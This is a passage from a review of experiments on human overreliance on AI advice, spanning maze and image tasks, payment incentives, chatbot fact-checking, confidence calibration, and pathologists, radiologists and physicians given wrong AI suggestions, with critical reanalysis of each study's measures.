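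An earlier analysis of the same experiment tested whether high cognitive load caused the errors, but found that students who missed dangers experienced significantly lower load than those who caught them. This is probably because looking things up takes effort, and the students who missed dangers skipped it. If so, load is partly a result of the decision to check, and comparing people who checked with people who didn't can't show whether load discourages checking. To find that out, researchers have to impose the load themselves and confirm that it made the task harder, and the long scenarios may not have made it harder.

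### Mazes that are hard to solve and easy to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct test of whether people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. Many earlier experiments had found that explaining an AI system's answer did not stop people from accepting wrong answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that reading those explanations had taken about as much effort as doing the task. On this view, an explanation should help only if it makes checking the answer much easier than working it out.

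In five studies, 731 online participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and, in most of the studies, was right 80% of the time. Easy mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's path, either highlighted on the maze or written beside it as a list of steps ("left, up, right, up"). When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

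When a path through a maze is highlighted, a person can check it by looking for a place where the line crosses a wall, instead of solving the maze. This saves a long search in a large maze but almost no effort in a small one. Written steps contain the same information, but the reader has to trace them one at a time.

| Change | Overreliance |
|---|---|
| Medium maze instead of easy, exit only | Rose |
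| Highlighted path added, easy maze | No clear change |
| Highlighted path added, medium maze | No clear change |
| Highlighted path added, hard maze | Fell |
| Written steps instead of highlighted path, medium or hard maze | Rose |
| $0.50 instead of $0.01 per correct answer, hard maze | Fell |

Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted that highlighting would also help in medium mazes. The estimated effect was in the predicted direction but too uncertain to support the prediction. Written steps were no better than giving no explanation.

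In another comparison, the AI's path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody who saw this accepted a wrong answer. The group had only 15 people, who each saw about three wrong answers, so the true acceptance rate may be somewhat above zero. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people accept whatever a machine suggests.

The last study measured the effort in money. Participants could earn 100 credits for doing a maze with only the suggested exit, or fewer credits for doing it with an explanation, and the lower offer changed with each of five choices. The difference between 100 and the final offer was the value they placed on the explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for highlighting in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more credits (just under two cents) for highlighting than for written steps.

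These results fit a deliberate choice to save effort, but most of them also have a simpler explanation, that people tried to check and failed. Someone reading a long list of steps may try hard to follow it, lose their place and give up. The researchers recorded answers but not whether anybody traced the path, so the results for difficulty and explanations can't distinguish people who failed at checking from people who decided not to check. The mazes were also unusually favourable to checking, because every wrong answer came with a visible error, such as a line through a wall. When a chatbot gives the wrong notice period, there is no such visible error.

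### When nobody can be sure of the answer

Anyone who keeps working at a large maze will find the exit, but a blurred photograph may look like a chair or a bottle however long one studies it. In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) gave 34 participants a task of the second kind. Participants had six seconds to identify the object in a noisy image from four choices. They then saw the answer of an AI system that was right 80% of the time, and had six more seconds to answer again. For half of the images, a heatmap also showed which areas had influenced the AI.

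Participants wore caps that recorded electrical activity in the brain. Activity in two frequency bands, theta and alpha, tends to change in opposite directions as mental work increases. The researchers used the ratio between the two to classify each person's first decisions as low or high workload. This classification matched the researchers' division of the images into easy and hard 79% of the time.

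On low-workload images, people with the AI's help were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. On high-workload images, they accepted wrong suggestions much more often but correct ones no more often. They ended up less accurate than the AI, so they would have done better by accepting every suggestion. Blind trust would have made them accept correct suggestions more often too, so the higher workload seems to have made them worse at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones. The heatmaps had no significant effect.

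The measure probably exaggerates the change. It compares how often people kept a correct answer with how often they adopted a wrong suggestion, and leaves out cases where they kept a wrong answer of their own. Suppose the AI is wrong about 100 images, and a person never makes the same mistake as the AI but switches to its answer half the time, whether or not their first answer was right. If their first answer is right for 90 of the images, they keep 45 correct answers and adopt 50 wrong suggestions, for a score of 45/95, or 47%. If it is right for only 40, the score is 20/70, or 29%. The score falls because the person has fewer correct answers to keep, even though they are just as willing to follow the AI. Zhang and colleagues found a larger drop than in this example, so the measure may not explain all of it.

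The experiment also provides little evidence about people who have time to think. Everyone had six seconds per image, whether it was hard or easy, and the researchers excluded anyone who missed the time limit more than ten times.

### Paying people to be right

Changing the payment is a cleaner test of the cost-benefit account than changing the difficulty, because it changes the value of a right answer without changing the maze or the explanation. In the payment study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of $0.01 per correct answer in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other. They accepted fewer wrong AI suggestions at the higher rate, so they could have caught at least some of the errors they accepted at the lower rate.

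Accepting the AI's answers was not unreasonable. The AI was right in 75% of the mazes in this study, so checking could add at most a quarter of the bonus on average, which is 12.5 cents at the higher rate and 0.25 cents at the lower. The standard payment in these studies was $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. Someone who valued their time at that rate should have been willing to spend up to about 37 seconds checking a maze at the higher rate, and less than one second at the lower. Many experiments on overreliance pay a flat fee, which makes a right answer worth even less. High acceptance in those experiments is therefore weak evidence of what people do when errors have consequences for them.

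Haduong and Smith used a different task and got less consistent results. An early version of their paper *Raising the Stakes*, from 2024, reported that pressure to perform improved reliance on AI. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then saw the AI's answer and judged again. The AI was wrong about roughly half of the reviews. Forty workers expected fixed pay. Another 45 expected to lose part of a bonus for each error, $0.80 out of $2 in one half of the session and $0.10 out of $1 in the other.

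Workers facing the large penalty were more likely than those on fixed pay to switch to the AI's verdict when it was right. The difference was statistically significant but tiny (0.023 on a scale where 1 means no overlap between the groups). Workers facing the large penalty were no better than those on fixed pay at rejecting wrong verdicts, and workers facing the small penalty were significantly worse. Accepting more correct advice is a reduction in underreliance, though Haduong and Smith described the main result as a reduction in overreliance. Final accuracy was 48% or 49% in every pay group, which is about chance. In a second experiment that added explanations, the benefit of the large penalty was not significant.

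The optimistic headline finding therefore rested on one of several comparisons, in a sample of 85 people left after the researchers discarded about three quarters of submissions. It is also unclear whether the larger penalty made people try harder. They considered the advice for an average of 69 seconds when the penalty was large and 63 seconds when it was small, but this difference was not significant.

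Higher stakes may have helped more with mazes than with reviews because people can see whether a maze path crosses a wall if they look carefully. The workers' accuracy suggests that they could tell very little from a careful look at a hotel review, and they had nothing else to consult. In the delegation model, the benefit of checking depends on the stakes multiplied by the person's skill at catching errors, so raising the stakes adds almost no benefit for someone whose skill is close to zero. Shaw and Nave's reasoning problems were more like the mazes because a few seconds of arithmetic exposed a wrong answer, and pay combined with feedback made people more selective on those problems.

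Pay is also a rough substitute for the stakes of real work. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that people weigh losses and gains differently, so their results might not apply to decisions that can do serious harm.

### Fifty questions in a row

Experiments on AI advice commonly give people 20 to 50 similar tasks in one sitting, which might wear down their willingness to check. Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested for this in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* They asked 47 people to guess a person's occupation from each of 50 short biographies, with an AI system suggesting an answer each time. They put exactly one wrong suggestion in every block of five so they could track overreliance through the session.

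It rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points from the first block to the last. In the groups that did everything in one session, the average time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to about 10. Practice may have made people read faster, but it alone should not have made them accept more errors.

Other participants did the blocks as ten short sessions at least an hour apart. If tiredness were the cause, overreliance should have been lower in these groups and should not have risen. Instead, it was somewhat higher on average and declined slightly only among those who saw no explanations. This was a poor test, however, because participants found the repeated sessions annoying and each of the four groups had only about a dozen people. Participants may also have noticed that the AI was usually right and decided to check it less, which would happen outside a laboratory too.

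An average over 50 tasks therefore mixes people's behaviour at the start and at the end. It is probably too pessimistic for someone who asks a chatbot one question a week and too optimistic for someone who uses one to process claims all day.

### People who check and people who don't

Some people check far more than others in the same situation. In the prescribing experiment, 34 of the 120 students opened the drug reference in every scenario and 11 never opened it. When students did open it, differences between individuals accounted for 23% of the variation in the share of their time they spent reading it. Swaroop and colleagues found similarly consistent differences in overreliance in the alien puzzles.

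Questionnaires have been less successful at identifying these people in advance. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected a highlighted path to matter less to people with a high need for cognition, who would make the effort without it. They did not find this pattern in hard mazes. In an unplanned analysis, they found it in medium ones, which might mean that hard mazes deterred even people who enjoy thinking. This result needs to be replicated, because they looked for it only after the main test had failed. Shaw and Nave's results for need for cognition and fluid intelligence also varied between studies.

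Ability and willingness to check are easy to confuse, because people who are good at a task also find checking less tiring and so have more reason to do it. Records of checking can partly separate the two by distinguishing people who never opened the evidence from people who opened it and still got the answer wrong. The prescribing logs contain many cases of each. When students looked up a medicine that had set off a false alert, 45.9% still withheld it, although the page they opened contradicted the alert. Students who avoided errors had spent a larger share of their time reading, so some of the others may have looked too briefly. Others may have read the page properly but not known how to interpret it.

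## What users know about the subject

A student who opens the right page of a drug reference still needs domain knowledge to understand it. Domain knowledge is what a user knows about the subject of the AI's answer, and it can help in two ways. A person who knows the subject may notice an error without looking anything up. For example, a caseworker who handles rent increases every week might spot a wrong notice period. Knowledge also makes a deliberate check easier and more reliable, because the caseworker knows which statute to open and can tell whether a clause applies.

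These two effects push the amount of checking in opposite directions. One worker in the delegation model has a checking skill of α = 0.5 and an AI system that is right 65% of the time. If knowledge lets this worker notice half of the AI's errors at a glance, only the other half remain to be found, so the net benefit of checking with effort s falls from 2.8·φ(s) − s to 1.4·φ(s) − s. The table shows the best effort for this worker and for one whose knowledge also doubles α.

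| | Checking skill α | Best effort | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices nothing at a glance | 0.5 | 0.67 | 40% |
| Notices half of the errors | 0.5 | 0.18 | 58% |
| Notices half and checks more skilfully | 1 | 0.34 | 70% |

Both knowledgeable workers check less than the first worker but catch more errors, so a low rate of checking among experts is weak evidence that they are careless.

People may overestimate how many errors they would notice. A worker who wrongly expects to spot half of the errors will also choose an effort of 0.18, but will catch only about 15% of them. Confident people may also reject correct advice because it conflicts with a mistaken belief.

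Domain knowledge is different from knowledge of AI and from confidence in one's own knowledge. A caseworker can know tenancy law well, not know that chatbots sometimes invent statutes, and be too sure of a rule that changed last year. Studies of lay users often ask them to rate their own knowledge, and these ratings mix knowledge with confidence.

### Looking up a chatbot's answers

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 online participants six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were right. Participants could question the chatbot further, click a web search button or use any other source, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited.

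Most participants checked either every answer or none. Not counting the use of chatbots and AI summaries, 82 visited web pages for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for only some. Yet when participants explained how they had decided, 115 described checking only under certain conditions, and many said that an answer had sounded wrong. There was no significant difference between how often they looked up the chatbot's wrong answers and its right ones, which suggests that these suspicions did not guide their searches well.

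Familiarity with the topic did not significantly predict checking either, but it did predict agreement with the chatbot. When people rated their familiarity one standard deviation higher, their odds of agreeing with the chatbot were about 40% higher if its answer was right and about 50% higher if it was wrong.

The choice of questions may explain why familiarity didn't protect people. Yazan and colleagues wrote most of them so that common sources would mislead. On the mirror question, the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants. The elephant study came five years after the bottlenose dolphin study but became more famous, so the wrong answer would have seemed right to someone who half remembered it. A biologist who knew both studies would presumably have noticed the error. Participants also rated their familiarity after answering, by which time the chatbot's explanation may have made the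 topic feel familiar.

Deliberately checking an answer could also mislead people. The chatbot wrongly named Venezuela as the South American country with the most plant species after Brazil, and Wikipedia's page on megadiverse countries supports that answer over the correct one, Colombia. This may partly explain why visiting more ordinary web pages did not predict higher accuracy. People who tended to consult other AI sources did score higher.

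Trust in chatbots was the most consistent predictor of checking. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other sources and more likely to agree with the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong. Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the six questions, though they interpret it as an attitude people already had. Someone who had just caught the chatbot in three errors had good reason to report less trust, so the association may partly reflect the effect of checking on trust.

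People who said they understood more AI terms were not significantly more likely to check the chatbot's output, but they were more accurate when it was wrong. Yazan and colleagues suggest that this knowledge helped these people evaluate what they found.

The effect of the chatbot's manner was less clear. About half of the participants got a warm version that praised each question and used emojis and emotional words. They agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often than participants who got the neutral version (p = 0.03), but warmth had no significant effect on agreement across all answers, on checking or on accuracy. Agreeing with more wrong answers does not necessarily reduce accuracy much, because a person who rejects one wrong option can still choose another wrong one.

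### Deciding whether to ask

People who know less about a subject may ask AI about it more often. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) had 810 volunteers judge whether ten statements about food were facts or myths. For each statement, participants could reveal an AI verdict and then an explanation. The verdicts were right for six of the ten statements. Participants who rated their knowledge of nutrition as average or below average asked for the verdict more often than those who rated it above average.

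The below-average group also spent about four seconds longer than the above-average group on the explanations they opened. The overall average was 14 seconds. They may have been more careful or needed longer to follow the text. Either way, reading the explanation was a poor check, because the researchers had asked ChatGPT to write arguments for many of the wrong verdicts.

When the verdict was wrong, people who looked at it were right 23% of the time, compared with 57% for those who didn't. When the verdict was right, the figures were 90% and 84%. Six of the ten verdicts were right, so people who looked averaged 63% and those who didn't averaged 73%. But ChatGPT's own answers had been right for 27 of the 30 statements in the full set. At that rate, the same figures would give averages of 83% and 81%.

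These comparisons cannot show how much the verdicts changed people's answers, because participants chose when to ask and probably asked when they were unsure.

### Declining to answer

Someone who doesn't know an answer can also say so. In the first two film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people admitted not knowing far less often when they could ask an AI model that was nearly always wrong. Three further experiments tested whether money would change that. Participants in the paid groups gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 3, the second of these experiments, a reminder of the payment appeared before every question.

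| | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |

In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and the results were similar. Paid participants declined to answer 39% of the questions without AI and 7% with it.

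When a right answer gains as much as a wrong answer loses, answering is worthwhile only for someone who is more likely to be right than wrong. Paid participants with AI answered nearly everything, even though they were right much less than half the time. They did not know how poor their answers were. In Study 2, their average confidence was 73.5, compared with 37.7 for paid participants without AI. If those ratings roughly reflect how likely they thought they were to be right, answering was reasonable given their mistaken belief, and a larger payment would not have corrected it.

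Payment made people more selective about asking the AI. In Study 3, paid participants asked it about 4.5 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants, which probably explains why payment improved accuracy among people with AI. Payment did not improve accuracy among people without AI in that study, perhaps because trying harder doesn't help much with a detail they never noticed. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining to answer, but they found no significant sign of this in any of the three experiments.

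The questions were so obscure that most people could only guess. The experiments are therefore much better evidence of how people act when they don't know the answer than of whether someone who knew the films well would have rejected the wrong answers.

### Misplaced confidence

If people check only what they feel unsure about, the value of their checks depends on how well their confidence matches their accuracy. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, classify people as overconfident when they are confident but wrong, and underconfident when they are unsure but right. Their participants could only accept or reject AI advice, but we can apply the same classification to checking.

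Suppose two caseworkers each receive 100 chatbot answers, 80 of which are right. Each accepts the 60 they feel sure are right and checks the other 40. Checking always yields the correct answer.

| | Sure: AI right | Sure: AI wrong | Unsure: AI right | Unsure: AI wrong | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-calibrated caseworker | 57 | 3 | 23 | 17 | 97 |
| Poorly calibrated caseworker | 45 | 15 | 35 | 5 | 85 |

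Both caseworkers do the same amount of checking and feel sure equally often, but the first catches 17 errors and the second catches 5. Checking 40 answers at random would catch 8 on average, for a score of 88, so the second caseworker would do better by ignoring their confidence. The second caseworker could be someone who learned the rules on deposits before they changed. If the chatbot gives the old rules too, its answers match the caseworker's memory and seem safe. The caseworker then spends their checking time on newer rules, which feel unfamiliar but the chatbot mostly gets right.

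Ma and colleagues analyzed only the cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's, because people tend to keep an answer that the AI confirms. In their first experiment, 94 people guessed whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year, then saw a prediction from an AI model with 75% accuracy. People whose confidence matched their accuracy less closely showed both more overreliance and more underreliance.

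People don't easily recognise when their confidence doesn't match their results. In a second experiment without AI, some participants got feedback on how the two compared, and others had to think of reasons why they might be wrong. Both methods brought confidence closer to results. Yet participants who received no help rated their own confidence as more appropriate than these two groups rated theirs, even though it matched their results less closely.

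In a third experiment, with 117 people, Ma and colleagues gave one group this feedback before the AI task. That group rejected correct advice less often than the group without feedback, but accepted incorrect advice about as often. The improvement may have little to do with how people used the AI. The feedback came with 20 practice cases and their correct answers, and the feedback group was already more accurate before seeing the AI's advice. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, the two groups' final accuracy was not significantly different.

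The AI's own confidence, which participants could see, also limited the benefit. People who had received feedback were more likely to side with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. This is sensible, and the AI's confidence was accurate on average, since the AI was right in nine of the ten high-confidence cases and six of the ten low-confidence ones. But its confidence was misleading in seven of the 20 cases, one where it was wrong with high confidence and six where it was right with low confidence. On cases like these, the feedback group made more errors than the other group.

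### When everyone knows the subject

Nearly everyone is an expert at recognising a bear or a bottle. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) asked 132 people to identify such things in distorted photographs. Each participant had help from one of three AI systems. One was less accurate than people, one was about as accurate, and one was more accurate. Participants saw how confident the AI was in each possible answer and learned the correct answer after every image.

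People did better with each of the three systems than without it, including the one that was less accurate than they were. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues conclude that there was no automation bias, by which they mean always choosing the AI's answer. That test is lenient, since even the user in the earlier example who accepted 15 of the AI's 20 errors would pass it. A more convincing result is that participants scored almost as well as they would have if every image that either the person alone or the AI got right had counted as correct, so they must usually have known whose answer to use.

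Tejeda Lemus and colleagues offer three explanations: people knew the task well and had a good sense of their own ability, rating their confidence made them think, and feedback taught them when the AI was reliable. The experiment can't separate these, because all three applied to every participant. Feedback alone could explain much of the result, since it strongly affected whether people accepted wrong answers in the chatbot experiment by Jones and colleagues. A caseworker also knows the task and their own ability well, but often lacks feedback because callers seldom ring back to say the advice was wrong.

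In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) compared a more familiar task with a less familiar one. In the first, 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. In the second, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about the first subject. In both tasks, people made a prediction, saw the AI's prediction and then made their final decision. Some also saw one of four kinds of explanation.

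The effects of the explanations differed greatly between the two tasks. This makes sense if people need domain knowledge to judge an explanation. Learning that an area's elevation led the AI to predict spruce is not much use to someone who doesn't know where spruce grows. But the tasks also differed in other ways, including how strongly people feel about them, and people who think they know about crime may not be able to predict it. Teaching half of the participants about forests and then giving everyone the forest task would be a cleaner test.

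### The theory of technology dominance

Accounting researchers Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance in 1998 to explain when professionals rely on decision aids and what happens when they do. The theory predicts that inexperienced users rely on them most. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) restates its eight propositions.

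The first four concern reliance. Among people with low to moderate experience, those with less experience rely on the aid more. Experienced people rely on it more when the task is complex, when they are used to the aid, and when its approach to the problem is much like their own. The next two concern decision quality. Novices with an expert-level aid risk making bad decisions because they may enter the wrong information and cannot judge whether the output is reasonable, whereas experts make better decisions with such an aid. The last two predict that long-term use erodes professionals' skills and slows the growth of knowledge in their field.

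Several studies that Sutton and colleagues review fit the predictions about novices. Jensen and colleagues found in 2010 that novices relied on an aid for detecting lies much more than experts did. Arnold and colleagues studied bankruptcy professionals in 2004 and found that an aid made novices' judgments more biased, while experts used it to reduce their usual biases. However, there was no evidence that the experts in Jensen's study looked at the information the aid provided about its reasoning, which suggests that expertise can reduce reliance without increasing checking.

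The experiments with lay users fit the theory only partly. Mei and colleagues' participants asked for AI verdicts more often when they rated their knowledge lower, as the theory predicts. In the fact-checking experiment, people who felt more familiar with a topic agreed more with the chatbot's wrong answers, though they should have agreed less if familiarity worked like experience. This result does not clearly refute the theory, because the theory concerns experience in doing a professional task, not familiarity such as having heard of a study about elephants. Comparisons of pathologists and radiologists with different amounts of experience are closer to what the theory describes.

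The original theory also does not treat confidence as a separate factor, although confidence was related to both kinds of reliance error in Ma and colleagues' experiments. *Lessons From The Literature On The Theory Of Technology Dominance*, a review of research on the theory, lists confidence and initial trust among the factors that could refine its predictions.

Even where novices rely on the aid most, they may be right to if it is more accurate than they are. The theory's proposition about poor decisions compares novices with experts, so it doesn't show whether novices would decide better without the aid. The bankruptcy study is more worrying because it found that the aid increased novices' bias.

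## Tests of clinicians with AI advice

Most participants in the experiments so far worked on puzzles or on subjects they knew little about. Doctors who test AI advice in their own specialty know far more about the subject, and they understand what a mistake could do to a patient.

*Stuck on Suggestions* summarises two reviews of older decision software that provide a baseline. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reported negative consultations at rates of 6% to 11% across several medical fields. Lyell and Coiera (2017) reported that the risk of a wrong clinical judgment rose by 26% after wrong advice. If that is a relative increase, doctors who would misjudge 20 of 100 cases alone would misjudge about 25 after wrong advice.

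### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports the first results of an experiment that *Stuck on Suggestions* analyses more fully. The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of a pathology staff, and 15 of them had more than 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. Pathologists do this routinely because genetic tests need a minimum amount of tumour DNA. If they overestimate the percentage, a laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour DNA, which makes a negative result unreliable.

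Participants estimated a percentage for each of 20 images alone, then repeated the task with AI on the same images after a two-week break. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working cell detector, so its mistakes were real. It was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The table shows the average distance between the estimates and the true percentage.

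| | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 13.6 points | 11.7 points |
| Ten-second countdown | 15.3 points | 12.2 points |

The AI significantly improved the estimates. The evidence that the countdown made them worse is weaker, since the effect was significant only in a one-tailed test of the unaided estimates.

To identify harm from wrong advice, Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing requires 25% tumour cells. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (7%), the AI was wrong and an expert who had been right without it became wrong too. In another 29, the AI helped an expert move from the wrong side to the correct one. The advice made the percentages more accurate on average, but it reversed slightly more right answers than wrong ones about whether a sample could be sequenced.

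The 7% is a share of all the estimates made with AI, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Suppose the AI was on the wrong side for five of the 20 images and the experts, working alone, judged 80% of those correctly. There would then have been 112 opportunities for a negative consultation, and the experts would have followed the AI's wrong advice in 34% of them. Depending on how often the AI is wrong, a rate of 7% can mean that experts resist nearly all bad advice or that they accept much of it.

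There were 19 negative consultations with the countdown and 19 without it. The resulting estimates were further from the truth with the countdown (off by 27.8 points on average, against 19.4), which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as more severe automation bias. But with so few cases, the standard error of this difference is about 6 points even if the cases are independent, so the 8-point gap could easily be chance.

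### Working one image through the reliance formula

The experiment measured reliance with a variant of the weight of advice:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

In a hypothetical image, 18% of the cells are tumour cells. A pathologist working alone estimates 20%. Two weeks later, the pathologist sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 32%. This moves 12 of the 20 points towards the AI's estimate, so reliance is 12/(8 + 12) = 0.6. The error has grown from 2 points to 14, and the consultation is negative because the pathologist's estimate has crossed the 25% line. If the pathologist had settled on 24%, reliance would have been 4/(16 + 4) = 0.2. The error would still have tripled, to 6 points, but the consultation would not count as negative because the estimate would have stayed below 25%.

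The formula gives the same result as the ordinary weight of advice when the final estimate lies between the first one and the AI's, but it is misleading when people move away from the advice. If the pathologist had settled on 10%, the ordinary weight would be −0.5, but this formula gives 10/(30 + 10) = 0.25, as if the estimate had moved toward the AI's. This matters because people who look at a difficult image again after two weeks will often give a different number even without advice. A comparison group that estimated everything twice without AI would have shown how much of the measured reliance, and how many of the negative consultations, came from this inconsistency.

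### Whether the extra reliance was a mistake

Average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.017). *Stuck on Suggestions* attributes the increase to strain on the experts' mental resources and treats it as a stronger anchoring bias. But the experts' own estimates apparently got worse under the countdown and the AI's did not, so some increase was justified.

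A rough calculation shows how much. If the expert's errors and the AI's are independent and average out to zero, the best weight to put on the AI is

expert's error variance / (expert's error variance + AI's error variance)

If 0.48 was the best weight on the AI's advice without the countdown, and the square of the average error approximates the variance, then the experts' variance was 13.55² = 184, which implies about 199 for the AI. Under the countdown, the experts' variance rises to 15.29² = 234 and the AI's stays at 199. The best weight becomes 234/(234 + 199) = 0.54, which is what the experiment found.

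The match is partly luck because the inputs are so uncertain, and 0.48 may not have been the right weight to begin with. Still, it shows that an increase of this size is not evidence of overreliance. The AI also reduced the average error by 3.1 points under the countdown and 1.8 points without it. That difference was not significant, but it gives no sign that hurried experts made worse use of the AI.

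The increase may not reflect a greater willingness to follow the AI. If haste makes people's estimates less consistent, their first and final estimates will be further apart, and the formula can count this difference as reliance. In a regression in the same paper, the AI's estimate also had more weight under the countdown (0.48 against 0.41), but this result has a similar weakness. An expert who ignored the AI and looked at the image again would still tend to give a final estimate correlated with the AI's, because both track the true percentage.

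A better test of appropriate reliance is whether experts followed good advice more than bad advice. In the regression, the AI's advice had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's unaided estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. This gap probably exaggerates how well experts could tell good advice from bad, because someone whose first estimate was unusually bad would tend to do better on a second look, and so move toward an accurate AI's estimate even without seeing it. Both weights also combine images with and without the countdown. Estimating them separately for each condition, with a control group that took a second look without advice, would show whether time pressure made experts worse at telling good advice from bad.

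More experienced participants relied on the AI less. The researchers divided experience into four bands, from under five years to over 15, and reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up. This implies a difference of 0.18 between the bottom and top bands for people with the same confidence, although only two participants were in the bottom band. The theory of technology dominance predicts that reliance falls with experience, but lower reliance can also mean rejecting more good advice. Experienced pathologists may also be more consistent from one occasion to the next, which would lower their score on this formula whatever they thought of the AI.

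### Radiologists at different stages of their careers

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured the accuracy of 27 radiologists separately for correct and wrong advice. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying breast images, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The last column of the table averages the two accuracy rates, weighted by the shares of correct and wrong suggestions among those 40 images.

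| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy when the suggestion was right, but it made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong. Accepting every suggestion in the second set would have scored 70%, and only the very experienced radiologists scored at least that high. The others also gave wrong ratings to about a fifth of the images for which the suggestion was right, so they weren't accepting every suggestion.

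After ten correct suggestions in a row, the radiologists had good reason to expect better than 70% accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes those ten images as a way to establish the system's credibility and cautions that the study measured responses to purported AI advice rather than to a product in use.

The study also did not measure how radiologists performed without AI, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. The very experienced radiologists' drop from 82% to 46% may therefore overstate the effect of the wrong suggestions, because some of those 12 images might have been difficult for them anyway.

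In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in an artery as an aneurysm, a bulge that can burst. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false mark on the screen. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

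The false marks roughly doubled the number of readings that raised some suspicion among inexperienced readers, from 11 to 23, but had no visible effect among very experienced readers. An average like the 26% in the older review can hide differences this large. However, each group in the aneurysm study probably had only three readers, so the result for the most experienced may not apply to others with similar experience.

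In a mammography study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists caught a median of 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that nothing was there. Eye tracking showed that they also fixated less and for a shorter time on the cases with these false prompts, which is close to a direct record of professionals checking less. However, more looking would not have caught every cancer. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research on "looking-but-not-seeing", in which people followed faulty automation even though they had opened enough information to recognise the fault.

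### Wrong diagnoses from a chatbot

A chatbot's errors may be more persuasive than a cell detector's because it gives a diagnosis with reasons rather than just a number. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and their usual reference sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

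The physicians scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning with unaltered ChatGPT recommendations and 73.3% when the recommendations for three of the six cases were flawed, an adjusted difference of 14 points. That difference is an average over all six cases, so if the errors did not lower scores in the three cases with sound advice, the loss in the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT.

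Training in AI did not make these physicians immune to its errors. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so the 14-point difference combines errors that the bad advice caused with errors that good advice would have prevented. For example, a physician who did not know what was wrong with a patient and got no useful advice from ChatGPT would add to the difference without having been misled.

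All the physicians had the same time limit, which averaged 12.5 minutes per case. The trial's registration on MedPath lists time constraints and fatigue among the conditions that can worsen automation bias, but the trial didn't vary either.

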